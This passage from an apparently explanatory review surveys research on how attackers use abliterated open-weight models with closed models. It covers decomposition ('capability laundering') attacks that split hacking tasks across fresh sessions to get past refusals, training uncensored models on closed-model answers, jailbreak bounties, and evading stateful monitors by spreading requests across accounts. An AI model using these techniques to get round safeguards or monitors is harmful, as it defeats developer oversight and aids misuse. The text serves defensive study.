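In most of these experiments, the weaker model plans its questions at the start and has little chance to revise them. Jones and colleagues expected attackers to get better results if the weaker model worked through the task itself and called the closed model whenever it needed help. Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* and called the attack "capability laundering".

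Only the orchestrator has access to the whole task. It inspects the target system, takes an action, reads the result and selects the next step. When it gets stuck, it can query the closed model for the missing fact, calculation or piece of code. Each query starts a new session, so the closed model has no access to the earlier ones. The closed model can test code in an empty workspace of its own but can't reach the target system. The orchestrator tests the answer, adds it to its work and continues.

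Supporting software keeps the orchestrator's notes, shortens long outputs and interrupts it when it keeps repeating the same steps. This software might make an orchestrator more successful on its own, so Russinovich and colleagues provided it both to orchestrators with access to the closed model and to those without.

The experiment used four orchestrators, all abliterated: Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.6-27B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. The results are some of the most direct evidence on whether abliterated models can manage long tasks, but they don't show how much abliteration reduced that ability, because the experiment didn't include the unedited versions.

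A task had to meet three conditions before success with the closed model counted as uplift.

1. The closed model solved the task in at least one of up to three attempts when asked directly. Otherwise it had no ability for the orchestrator to borrow.
2. The closed model explicitly refused the whole task when the researchers added a prompt that told it not to help with attacks. Otherwise the attacker could simply have asked.
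3. The orchestrator failed all its attempts, up to three, with the supporting software but without the closed model. Otherwise it didn't need the help.

The tasks came from two collections. CyBench contains puzzles from security competitions, where the solver has to recover a hidden string of text. BountyBench uses known flaws in real software, and an attack passes only if it works on the flawed version and fails on the repaired one. Both allow automatic marking, so these results don't depend on an AI judge. Russinovich and colleagues used 43 tasks from each and allowed up to three attempts with the closed model's help. The table covers the tasks that met all three conditions and shows how many of them each orchestrator then solved.

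| Orchestrator | CyBench, with GPT-5.5 | CyBench, with Claude Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, with GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, with Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Opus solved fewer tasks directly, so its percentages, which often look better, cover a smaller and different set of tasks. On CyBench tasks that met the conditions with both closed models, the orchestrator did about as well whichever one it consulted. Muse solved the same six tasks with either model.

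### How much depends on the orchestrator

The two Gemma models differ mainly in size. GPT-5.5 could solve 32 of the CyBench tasks when asked directly. The larger Gemma solved 18 of these with only the supporting software, and 8 of the remaining 14 with GPT-5.5's help. The smaller Gemma solved 11 with only the software, and just 2 of the remaining 21 with help. The larger model was the better orchestrator and gained more from the help, even though it had fewer tasks left to solve. Across all 32 tasks, consulting GPT-5.5 added 25 percentage points to the larger model's score and 6 to the smaller one's.

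Task difficulty doesn't fully explain the smaller model's results. Its 21 tasks included all 14 that the larger model had failed alone. With GPT-5.5's help, the smaller model solved none of those 14 and only two of the other seven, which the larger model could already do without help.

The trend can't continue forever, because an orchestrator that could solve everything alone would gain nothing from a closed model. A closed model probably helps an attacker most when the attacker's own model is good enough to use the help but still needs it. Qwen3-235B may already have been past that point when paired with GPT-5 on the biology questions. It is unclear where that point is for hacking, because the best of the four orchestrators was still improving and is much smaller than the leading open-weight models.

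BountyBench shows the lower end of the range. Alone, Muse solved only one of the 23 tasks that GPT-5.5 could do, and with GPT-5.5's help it solved none of the other 22. But a model's ability without help doesn't fully predict how well it uses help. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B each solved 14 of the 43 BountyBench tasks alone. Each had nine tasks left that GPT-5.5 could do, and eight of those were the same for both models. With GPT-5.5's help, Gemma solved three more tasks and Qwen solved none.

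Russinovich and colleagues compared the records of one task to find out what went wrong. Gemma-4-31B first read the relevant files and the conditions for passing. It then consulted the closed model three times, each time about the problem blocking it, and tested each answer before moving on. It finished in 11 rounds with either closed model.

Muse failed all six of its attempts at the same task. In its three attempts with Opus, it sent Opus 18, 21 and 27 requests for help. It repeatedly told Opus to read files that only Muse could open, and it resent questions that Opus had already answered. Opus refused 19 of the requests. An attacker with a poor orchestrator therefore gets less help from the closed model and leaves its developer a longer and more suspicious record.

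### How far the hacking results go

The experiments used few tasks, so the success rates are uncertain. Eight successes out of 14 is 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 82%. The larger Gemma with Opus succeeded on two of three BountyBench tasks, which is compatible with almost any underlying rate.

Choosing tasks that the orchestrator had failed also makes the help look more effective than it is. Suppose an orchestrator has a 20% chance of solving a task at each attempt. It will fail three times in a row about half the time, and the task will count as beyond its ability. Given three more attempts, it will succeed about half the time, even if the closed model contributes nothing. A second round of unaided attempts at the selected tasks would have shown how many of the successes came from the extra attempts alone. Russinovich and colleagues treat the rates as mainly descriptive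 for a related reason. Luck can't explain everything, though, since the records of the larger Gemma show it using the closed model's answers in its next steps.

The source of the refusals matters more for judging the danger from real services. GPT-5.5 refused those 32 CyBench tasks only after the researchers added their prompt. It solved them with OpenAI's own safeguards in place, so an attacker would not have needed an uncensored model. It isn't surprising that OpenAI's safeguards allowed these tasks, because many people learn computer security through competition puzzles.

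The experiment shows that splitting a task can get round an instruction to refuse it, on tasks that OpenAI hadn't chosen to block. Russinovich and colleagues regard the added prompt as making the test harder for the attacker. The prompt appeared before and after every question from the orchestrator, on top of the developer's own protections, and the closed model still gave useful answers. That is a fair point about refusals, but a developer that wanted to block such tasks could do more than add a prompt. It could also train classifiers on them and review the account's history.

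### A smaller gain in biology

Russinovich and colleagues couldn't apply the three conditions to biology. The closed models' safeguards blocked many direct requests, so the researchers couldn't tell what the models could do without them, and no automatic test can tell whether a written plan would work. Instead, they had Grok-4.3, another closed model, score the answers out of 100, using marking schemes written by a human expert. Gemma-4-31B was the orchestrator. The scores below are averages across five answers to each of 40 harmful requests.

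| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 62.3 |
| With the supporting software | 75.3 |
| With the software and a closed model | 83.1 |

The last score was the same whether the orchestrator consulted GPT-5.5 or Grok-4.3. GPT-5.5 scored about zero when given the requests directly, so the orchestrator got some help from a model that wouldn't answer those requests.

The supporting software contributed 13 points, however, and the closed model only about 8. An attacker with the software but no closed model would therefore get most of the improvement, and the developers of closed models cannot prevent that. Comparing only the first and last rows would have made the closed model appear to contribute almost 21 points.

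Some of the software's contribution may come from information from the marking scheme, which the orchestrator received along with the software, rather than from real ability. Both scores with the software share this advantage, so it doesn't explain the closed model's 8 points.

Another weakness is that the judge, Grok-4.3, marked answers it had helped to produce. It gave the answers prepared with GPT-5.5 the same average score, so there is no sign that it favoured its own, but it could still have given higher scores to fluent, detailed writing from either source. Russinovich and colleagues had an expert review the answers and still caution that a higher score may not mean a plan would work better in practice. A person following a plan can also fail at a step that reads well on paper.

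## Experiments that train an uncensored model on a closed model's answers

In a decomposition attack, the attacker has to query the closed model for every new task, and each query gives its developer another chance to notice the attack. An attacker who instead trains the uncensored model on the closed model's answers needs the closed model only while collecting them. After that, the attacker sends the harmful questions only to the trained model on their own computer, where the closed model's developer can't see or stop them.

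The bakery's rival, for example, could ask the assistant for 5,000 recipes for bread, scones and sponge cakes, and train its own model on them. None of these recipes has to contain any part of the secret one. The rival hopes that training on so many good recipes will improve the model's baking advice in general, including its advice about ginger biscuits.

### The main experiment

Kaunismaa and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, measured how much skill carries over from a harmless subject to a hazardous one. They used eight hazardous chemistry tasks from earlier tests of Anthropic's classifiers and abliterated versions of four open-weight models with between 8 and 72 billion weights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the closed model, answered 5,000 questions on a harmless neighbouring subject, and the researchers fine-tuned each open-weight model on the answers. To ensure that hazardous content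 couldn't account for the results, they had a model rate the material for danger before fine-tuning and removed anything above a low threshold, which a real attacker would have no reason to do.

They reported the results as the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (trained − original) / (closed − original)

The share of the gap that training recovers is the open-weight model's gain in score divided by the difference between its original score and the closed model's score when nothing stops the closed model from answering. For example, if the open-weight model scores 2 out of 10 before training and 4 after, and the closed model would score 7, the training has recovered (4 − 2) / (7 − 2), or 40%, of the gap.

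Averaged over the eight tasks, the training recovered 38.8% of the gap for Llama 3.3 70B and 24.7% for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Each percentage is a share of that model's own gap to the closed model, so the larger model didn't necessarily gain more points. For example, if the small model had scored 1 before training, the large one 3 and the closed model 7, both would have gained about 1.5 points.

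Some of the improvement might have come from training on any relevant text, so Kaunismaa and colleagues repeated the training with open textbooks and with questions and answers that the open-weight model had written itself. Both sources produced small gains at best and sometimes made the model worse. The self-written material is the better comparison, because only the model that produced the training data changed. The textbooks weren't in question-and-answer form and stopped at undergraduate level, so they don't show what an attacker could get from more advanced published work.

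### What changed the size of the gain

The same Llama model recovered much more of the gap, 71.1%, when it was trained on answers from a better closed model, Claude 4 Opus. Kaunismaa and colleagues still measured that gap against the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the trained model hadn't come 71.1% of the way to Opus. If the bakery replaced its assistant, which scored 7, with one that scored 9, and the rival's model rose from 2 to 5.5 by learning from the new one, the rival would have recovered 70% of the gap to the old assistant but only 50% of the gap to the new one. The measure can also exceed 100% if the trained model outscores Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the Llama model did on one task, where it reached about 180%.

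The improvement held for each successive release from both Anthropic and OpenAI. An open-weight model can therefore become more dangerous after publication by learning from closed models that didn't exist when its developer tested it. But an attacker can also wait and download a better open-weight model. The experiment compares the trained Llama with the original Llama, whereas an attacker today would compare the trained Llama with the best uncensored model available. It is unclear how much the training would improve that model. In the decomposition experiments on biology questions, the strongest open-weight model gained nothing from GPT-5.

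As the researchers collected more answers, scores on some tasks levelled off at about 500 answers, while scores on others kept rising up to 10,000, the most they tried.

The subject of the answers had a more consistent effect. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B trained on different sets of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training data | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 50.9% |
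| Harmless answers, closest subject | 33.7% |
| Harmless answers, next closest subject | 28.6% |
| Harmless answers, three more distant scientific subjects | 7.4% to 16.9% |

The harmless answers were similar in length and format whatever their subject, so the model can't have improved only by copying Claude's style. The steep fall is fairly good news for developers, who might prevent most of the gain by restricting only a narrow range of harmless material. That range would still include much that students and working scientists need.

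The difference between 50.9% and 33.7% suggests that safeguards reduce an attacker's gain by about a third when they limit the attacker to harmless answers. The true reduction may be larger, because the researchers removed from the harmful data anything that mentioned the substances in the test tasks, and an attacker with an unguarded model wouldn't do that.

Changing the closed model that supplied the answers had a larger effect than the safeguards did. Harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus recovered more of the gap than harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though the two sets of questions weren't the same. A developer that improves its models without changing its safeguards could therefore give this kind of attacker more help. In a variant of the attack, answers from a closed model guarded by classifiers were about as useful for training as answers from an unguarded one.

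### How far to trust the scores

Another AI model scores each answer by comparing each part with the same part of several reference answers. To check this method, Kaunismaa and colleagues showed weapons experts 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks and asked which answer in each pair was more likely to work. The method agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Counting technical keywords agreed 75% of the time, only slightly more than always choosing the longer answer (72%). Keyword counting would also have given a more alarming result, with Llama 3.3 70B recovering 61.5% of the gap.

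Choosing the better of two answers is easier than deciding whether either would work. The researchers' method caught only about half of the errors they planted, and in chemistry one wrong step can ruin all the later steps. A trained model could write answers that experts consistently prefer but that still fail.

The researchers also applied both methods to published, expert-vetted procedures for harmless tasks. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 8, the published procedures averaged 4.6, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers 2.6 and Llama's 0.8, so Claude was slightly further below the vetted procedures than Llama was below Claude. (The keyword method was badly wrong here, giving Claude's answers about twice the score of the vetted procedures.) If the hazardous tasks are similar, a model that recovered the whole gap between Llama and Claude would still write much worse instructions than those in published,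 expert-vetted procedures.

No one followed the hazardous instructions, and written answers leave out much of what determines whether a person could carry them out. The person may be unable to get the materials, lack the practical skill, or fail to notice when something has gone wrong. A model that writes better instructions might also be no better at explaining why a step failed.

The share of the gap recovered also doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. Suppose a biscuit has to score 5 to fool any taster. The rival's model went from 2 to 4 by recovering 40% of the gap to an assistant that scores 7, so tasters can still tell the difference. If the assistant scored 10, recovering the same 40% would take the rival's model to 5.2, which is above the threshold. Kaunismaa and colleagues consider this the main reason for concern, since training on the answers of a closed model far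 beyond some dangerous level of ability could bring an open-weight model up to that level, even if it remained well behind the closed model.

### Companies that copy closed models

Companies also train models on other models' answers for commercial reasons, and on a far larger scale. This technique is called distillation. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but they object when competitors distill their models without permission.

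The three campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 totaled 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes further campaigns by seven Chinese AI developers. The table gives the number of exchanges the report attributes to five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
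| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Developers who train on a closed model's answers seem to want the newest model available, which fits the finding that better closed models give more useful answers. When Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese company, Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

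Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes frequent attempts to copy Gemini during 2025. One campaign used over 100,000 prompts and appeared to aim at reproducing Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. In a joint advisory on distillation (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

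Most of these figures come from the companies being copied or from a government that regards China as a rival, and outsiders can't check how they attributed the traffic. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found that distillation had become mainstream in Chinese industry. In one 2024 project, university researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training Qwen2.5-72B. Kaunismaa and colleagues used a similar number of answers, and Qwen2.5-72B was one of their four models.

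According to the same review, distillation isn't illegal and can't reproduce everything a leading model can do. Chinese officials defended it to their American counterparts as a standard technique, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data. Many uncensored models start as Chinese open-weight models, so the more distillation has helped Chinese developers, the further preventing it would leave future uncensored models behind closed ones.

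### Where copying meets misuse

The companies in these reports mostly wanted skills they could sell, such as programming, reasoning and operating software. Google found that private companies and researchers were behind the attempts to copy Gemini, and saw no direct attacks on its models by the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Those groups used Gemini for help with hacking and researching their targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group treats copying as intellectual property theft, which mainly threatens developers rather than ordinary users.

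A company that trains a model on a closed model's answers for commercial reasons can still contribute to misuse if it publishes the new model's weights. Somebody else can then remove the new model's refusals, and a criminal who downloads the result benefits from the closed model's answers without sending the closed model a message.

Anthropic's account of Zhipu comes closest to describing an uncensored model trained on a closed model's answers. Before releasing the open-weight GLM-5.3, Zhipu set out to copy hacking skills from American models. It tried Claude Fable first but gave up because the model's safeguards made the answers harder to get. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, which its staff judged to be less well guarded. Abliterated versions of GLM-5.3 are now among the more capable uncensored models in circulation. Anthropic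 doesn't say how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from this campaign, and it is describing a competitor. But if the account is accurate, safeguards meant to stop hackers also hindered copying, and Zhipu responded by switching to models with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic also says that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little on those subjects. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, where training on answers about distant subjects helped only slightly. The amount and kind of training data may explain the difference. Commercial copiers collect millions of exchanges and try to obtain the closed model's reasoning, which could improve the copy's performance on almost anything, while Kaunismaa and colleagues used a few thousand finished answers. Anthropic gives no figures for its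 finding, so it is hard to tell whether this explanation is right.

It also warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a copy. A company that copies Claude can add its own refusals, as Zhipu evidently did with GLM-5.2, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

None of these reports describes anyone training an uncensored model on a closed model's answers in order to do harm. Such a person would be much harder to notice than Alibaba, whose campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, Alibaba would have needed less than three minutes to collect as many answers as Kaunismaa and colleagues used.

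### Defences against copying

Anthropic uses classifiers to detect attempts at copying, bans the accounts involved, and may ask suspicious customers for proof of identity. It also tries to hide Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before it answers, and shows customers a summary instead. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the data copiers obtain has fallen by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to the amount of reasoning extracted, not to ordinary answers.

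Training a model to copy a closed model works better with the closed model's full reasoning, but summaries of that reasoning still help. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language news article, reports Anthropic's own tests on fixing software faults. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. If the model scored 60% before training, using summaries removed about two-fifths of the gain, and if it scored 70%, more than four-fifths.

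These defences are expensive. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic. It says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests, but some legitimate developers have had to update their software, and customers now pay for most requests that the classifiers block. Anthropic points out that a developer who does nothing keeps the copiers' money. It also wants other developers to adopt similar defences, because copiers will otherwise move to less protected models, as Zhipu did.

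Google has defences that can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. The three US agencies similarly recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers. They also recommend that companies improve detection and share information with each other. But a customer whom the developer wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way of knowing why.

Uren (*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026) doubts that government action will do much to stop the copying of American models. The copying is a by-product of a grey market that sells access to these models to students, programmers and hobbyists in China, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Sellers can charge so little partly because they also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI companies. A copier can therefore buy a closed model's answers to other people's questions, which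 banning the copier's own accounts wouldn't prevent. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime bought such answers.

Many of these measures are also poorly suited to stopping a lone attacker. Anthropic's February report lists the signs of copying as huge volumes of requests on a few subjects, repetitive wording and coordination among many accounts. A few thousand questions from one customer would show these signs only weakly, although their narrow subject might still reveal the copying. Hiding Claude's reasoning wouldn't have prevented the gains that Kaunismaa and colleagues measured, because they trained their models on the ordinary answers that any customer receives.

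## Tests of closed-model safeguards against assisted attackers

A closed model's safeguards can only stop attacks that involve sending it messages. These are jailbreaks, decomposition attacks and the collection of answers for training. Refusal training and classifiers depend on the content of a message or answer, so they are far better at stopping jailbreaks than harmless-looking questions. Monitoring and identity checks depend on who is asking and what else they have asked. They can expose decomposition attacks and the collection of training data only if the developer can tell which requests are part of the same attack.

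### Classifiers that screen each exchange

Anthropic published its first large test of safeguard classifiers in early 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. They used a model without refusal training to write examples of each kind, then trained one classifier to screen users' messages and another to screen answers as the main model wrote them. They also used a model without refusals to invent new jailbreaks for the training data. Defenders can evidently use uncensored models too, and a leading developer's models are probably better than an attacker's.

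Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one approach that works on most forbidden questions in a subject. They consider universal jailbreaks the main danger in weapons-related subjects, because a beginner needs help with many steps and can't check the answers. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but only because of a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

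That prototype refused far more requests than later versions. The researchers then built a more lenient version, which refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3,000 hours of attacks tested the prototype, not this more practical version.

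By January 2026 Anthropic had classifiers that needed much less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared an older system with three newer ones. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions, and the researchers called an attack high-risk if it got more than five answered with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gave.

| System | Testers' attempts | High-risk attacks found | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Ordinary requests refused |
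|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for messages and answers (oldest) | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A check of the model's internal activity, then a classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The check in the bottom row needs almost no extra computation, because it uses internal activity that the guarded model has already produced. Only about 5.5% of exchanges go on to the separate classifier. Outsiders can't see a closed model's internal activity, so an attacker would probably find it hard to use a downloaded model to practice evading this check.

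The 3.5% is a share of the compute used by the oldest classifiers, not by the main model. If those classifiers used about as much compute as the lenient version from 2025, the newest system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the main model.

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one exchange in 2,000, and some of the refused exchanges were presumably real attacks. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the check on internal activity flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did, so a biology student is more likely to be wrongly refused than someone planning a holiday.

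The evidence that the classifiers now need less compute is much stronger than the evidence that they have become harder to beat. At the success rate in the third row of the table, 198,000 attempts would be expected to produce between one and two high-risk attacks, so finding one is little evidence of improvement. Even at the oldest system's rate, testers had about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between some of the tests.

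Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system. The one high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, and it didn't work on all eight questions. Testers made about two attempts a minute, which suggests that some used scripts. On the system in the third row, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, which took "substantial effort and automated tools". The table leaves out these successes, although these experts come closest to the assisted attacker who might worry a developer.

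### Government tests

The UK's AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, although some now take much longer to find. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for biological misuse. That effort rose from minutes to several hours, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

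Safeguards have improved unevenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about these tests, the speaker from AISI's red team says that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse, and contrasts this with other harmful subjects on the same model. The speaker attributes the gains to companies' targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers, rather than to the models becoming more capable.

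According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's testers took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips despite its safeguards.

AISI's testers do use automation. The Star describes another test in which a model refused a dangerous request, and the testers used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such an algorithm can do the same repetitive work as an uncensored model, though it may not be one itself.

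Testers' hours are a poor measure of how hard an attack is, because a search that runs overnight takes very little of an expert's time but many requests. In a real service, those requests would build up on somebody's account, so developers could learn more from counting requests than from counting hours.

### Whether a jailbreak makes a model less capable

Cunningham and colleagues used harmless graduate-level science questions to measure how much jailbreaks worsen a model's answers. They tested two jailbreaks of kinds that had got past the older classifiers. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other.

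Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested whether developers can count the performance loss caused by jailbreaks as extra protection. They tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers, on five Claude models. They used five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mainly in biology, as harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of presenting the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

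Developers sometimes support a decision to release a model with a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough. Zhu and colleagues advise against relying on lost ability in a safety case, and their results bear this out. An average over 28 jailbreaks includes many clumsy ones, whereas an attacker can choose the best. When they ran AISI's automated attack against Anthropic's deployed classifiers, it cost Opus 4.6 only about 2% of its score. On the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers, the attack also got 92% to 100% of a set of 25 harmful biology requests past them. (The model itself may still have refused some of those requests.)

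The loss of ability from jailbreaking also shrinks as models improve, and a weakened strong model can still be better than an intact older one. On every test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 had a higher average score than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. The jailbroken Opus might still be several per cent above a level of ability that a developer had judged dangerous.

Across all the models, the jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary trial of longer work by an AI agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. A loss that large would be a serious handicap, but nobody knows yet whether it will shrink with better models, as the losses on short questions did.

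None of the 28 jailbreaks were written by an attacker model, which limits what they show about uncensored models. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Nikolić and colleagues that PAIR and TAP, which repeatedly rewrite the request, could reduce older target models' performance by over 90%. A rewritten question may no longer be the one the attacker wanted answered. Newer models might lose much less performance under such attacks, but this needs separate testing. A decomposition attack mostly avoids this loss because the closed model receives plain questions and can answer them as well as it normally would.

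### Judging users by their whole record

In 2025, Brown and colleagues measured how well classifiers detect decomposition attacks. They used a standard measure, AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

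An off-the-shelf safeguard classifier scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the separate pieces of a decomposition attack. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on the pieces. The harmless cases were also biology questions, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising the subject.

Brown and colleagues then tried stateful monitoring. Each user had a history of between 10 and 400 requests, and the monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious. A second model read these together and decided whether the user was an attacker. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the second model, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained classifier, which has 8 billion parameters, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. A larger model is presumably better at noticing what scattered requests have in common.

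The monitor did worse when incriminating requests made up a smaller part of a user's history. An attacker who planned for the monitor could still significantly raise its rate of false alarms, whichever model did the judging.

An alarm also has to come at the right time, because an early one interrupts a user who has done nothing wrong yet and a late one may come after data has been stolen. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) built about 6,200 simulated conversations with AI agents and tested 17 monitor set-ups on them. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks. But every monitor did poorly on these attacks when success required the first alarm to come after the agent had committed itself to something harmful and before it had finished the whole task.

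Filtering an agent's final answer has a similar weakness. In tests on two small open-weight models, Mia and colleagues found that a defence could block an unsafe answer after the agent had taken unsafe steps in its planning or use of tools. The benefits of defences varied widely between models and attacks, and some defences caused many wrongful refusals and long delays.

### How false alarms accumulate

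Attackers are rare, so a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 can wrongly flag many innocent users even if its error rate among them is small. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of them attackers. The AUC alone doesn't determine how many attackers the monitor catches, so suppose also that the suspicion scores of attackers and innocent users follow bell curves of equal width. The developer can choose how high a score must be to trigger an alarm.

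| Innocent users who set off an alarm | False alarms | Attackers caught | Attackers among the users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 45 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 21 | 1 in 470 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6 | 1 in 170 |

A developer that banned everyone in the middle row would lose about 10,000 customers to remove 21 attackers. Having staff review each case for ten minutes instead would take about 1,700 hours. The better monitor is still an improvement, because a monitor with an AUC of 0.71 would catch only six attackers while flagging the same 1% of innocent users.

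Repeating the check increases the number of innocent users who are wrongly flagged. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm every month, about 11% would have at least one within a year. In practice, the false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as toxicologists and security researchers. Fewer users would then be flagged, though each would be flagged more often, and they may be the customers with the best reasons for asking the questions that trigger the alarms.

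### Attacks spread across accounts

In the tests so far, the developer has known which requests came from the same person. An attacker can hide this by using several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to recover some of that information by grouping similar requests from all accounts as they arrive. When a group looks suspicious enough, another model reads its requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. About 99% of traffic skips this second step, so most users would notice no delay.

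In one attack test, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b divided security puzzles among separate sessions of the closed model GPT-5.2. It solved 37% to 40% of a difficult set this way and none on its own. Its unaided attempts used simpler supporting software, which may account for part of the difference.

The researchers hid these attacks among ordinary conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught 75% with a similar rate of wrong refusals. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks and the standard one 55%, and each wrongly refused something in 1.5% of the harmless conversations.

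Attacks are surely much rarer in real traffic than in the test. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, a service with a million harmless conversations and 100 attacks would get 66 correct alarms and about 14,700 false ones. The test also counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, though one refusal might only delay the attacker.

Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve it, but the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks. Testers whose jailbreak had failed kept trying similar variants of it in new sessions and from new accounts. An uncensored model that repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak would probably produce the same pattern.

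Sun and colleagues, in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, reach a much gloomier conclusion. They assume that the attacker can always send a request from an account that the developer can't connect to any other. In the bakery, the rival might need to know how treacle changes the browning, and nine ordinary customers might ask the same question that day. The assistant can stop the rival by refusing all ten, at the cost of nine disappointed customers. If it refuses each of them with a probability of one in three, it disappoints three customers on average, and the rival still succeeds two times out of three. The general rule for attackers who try once is

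success rate = 1 − *B*/*D*,

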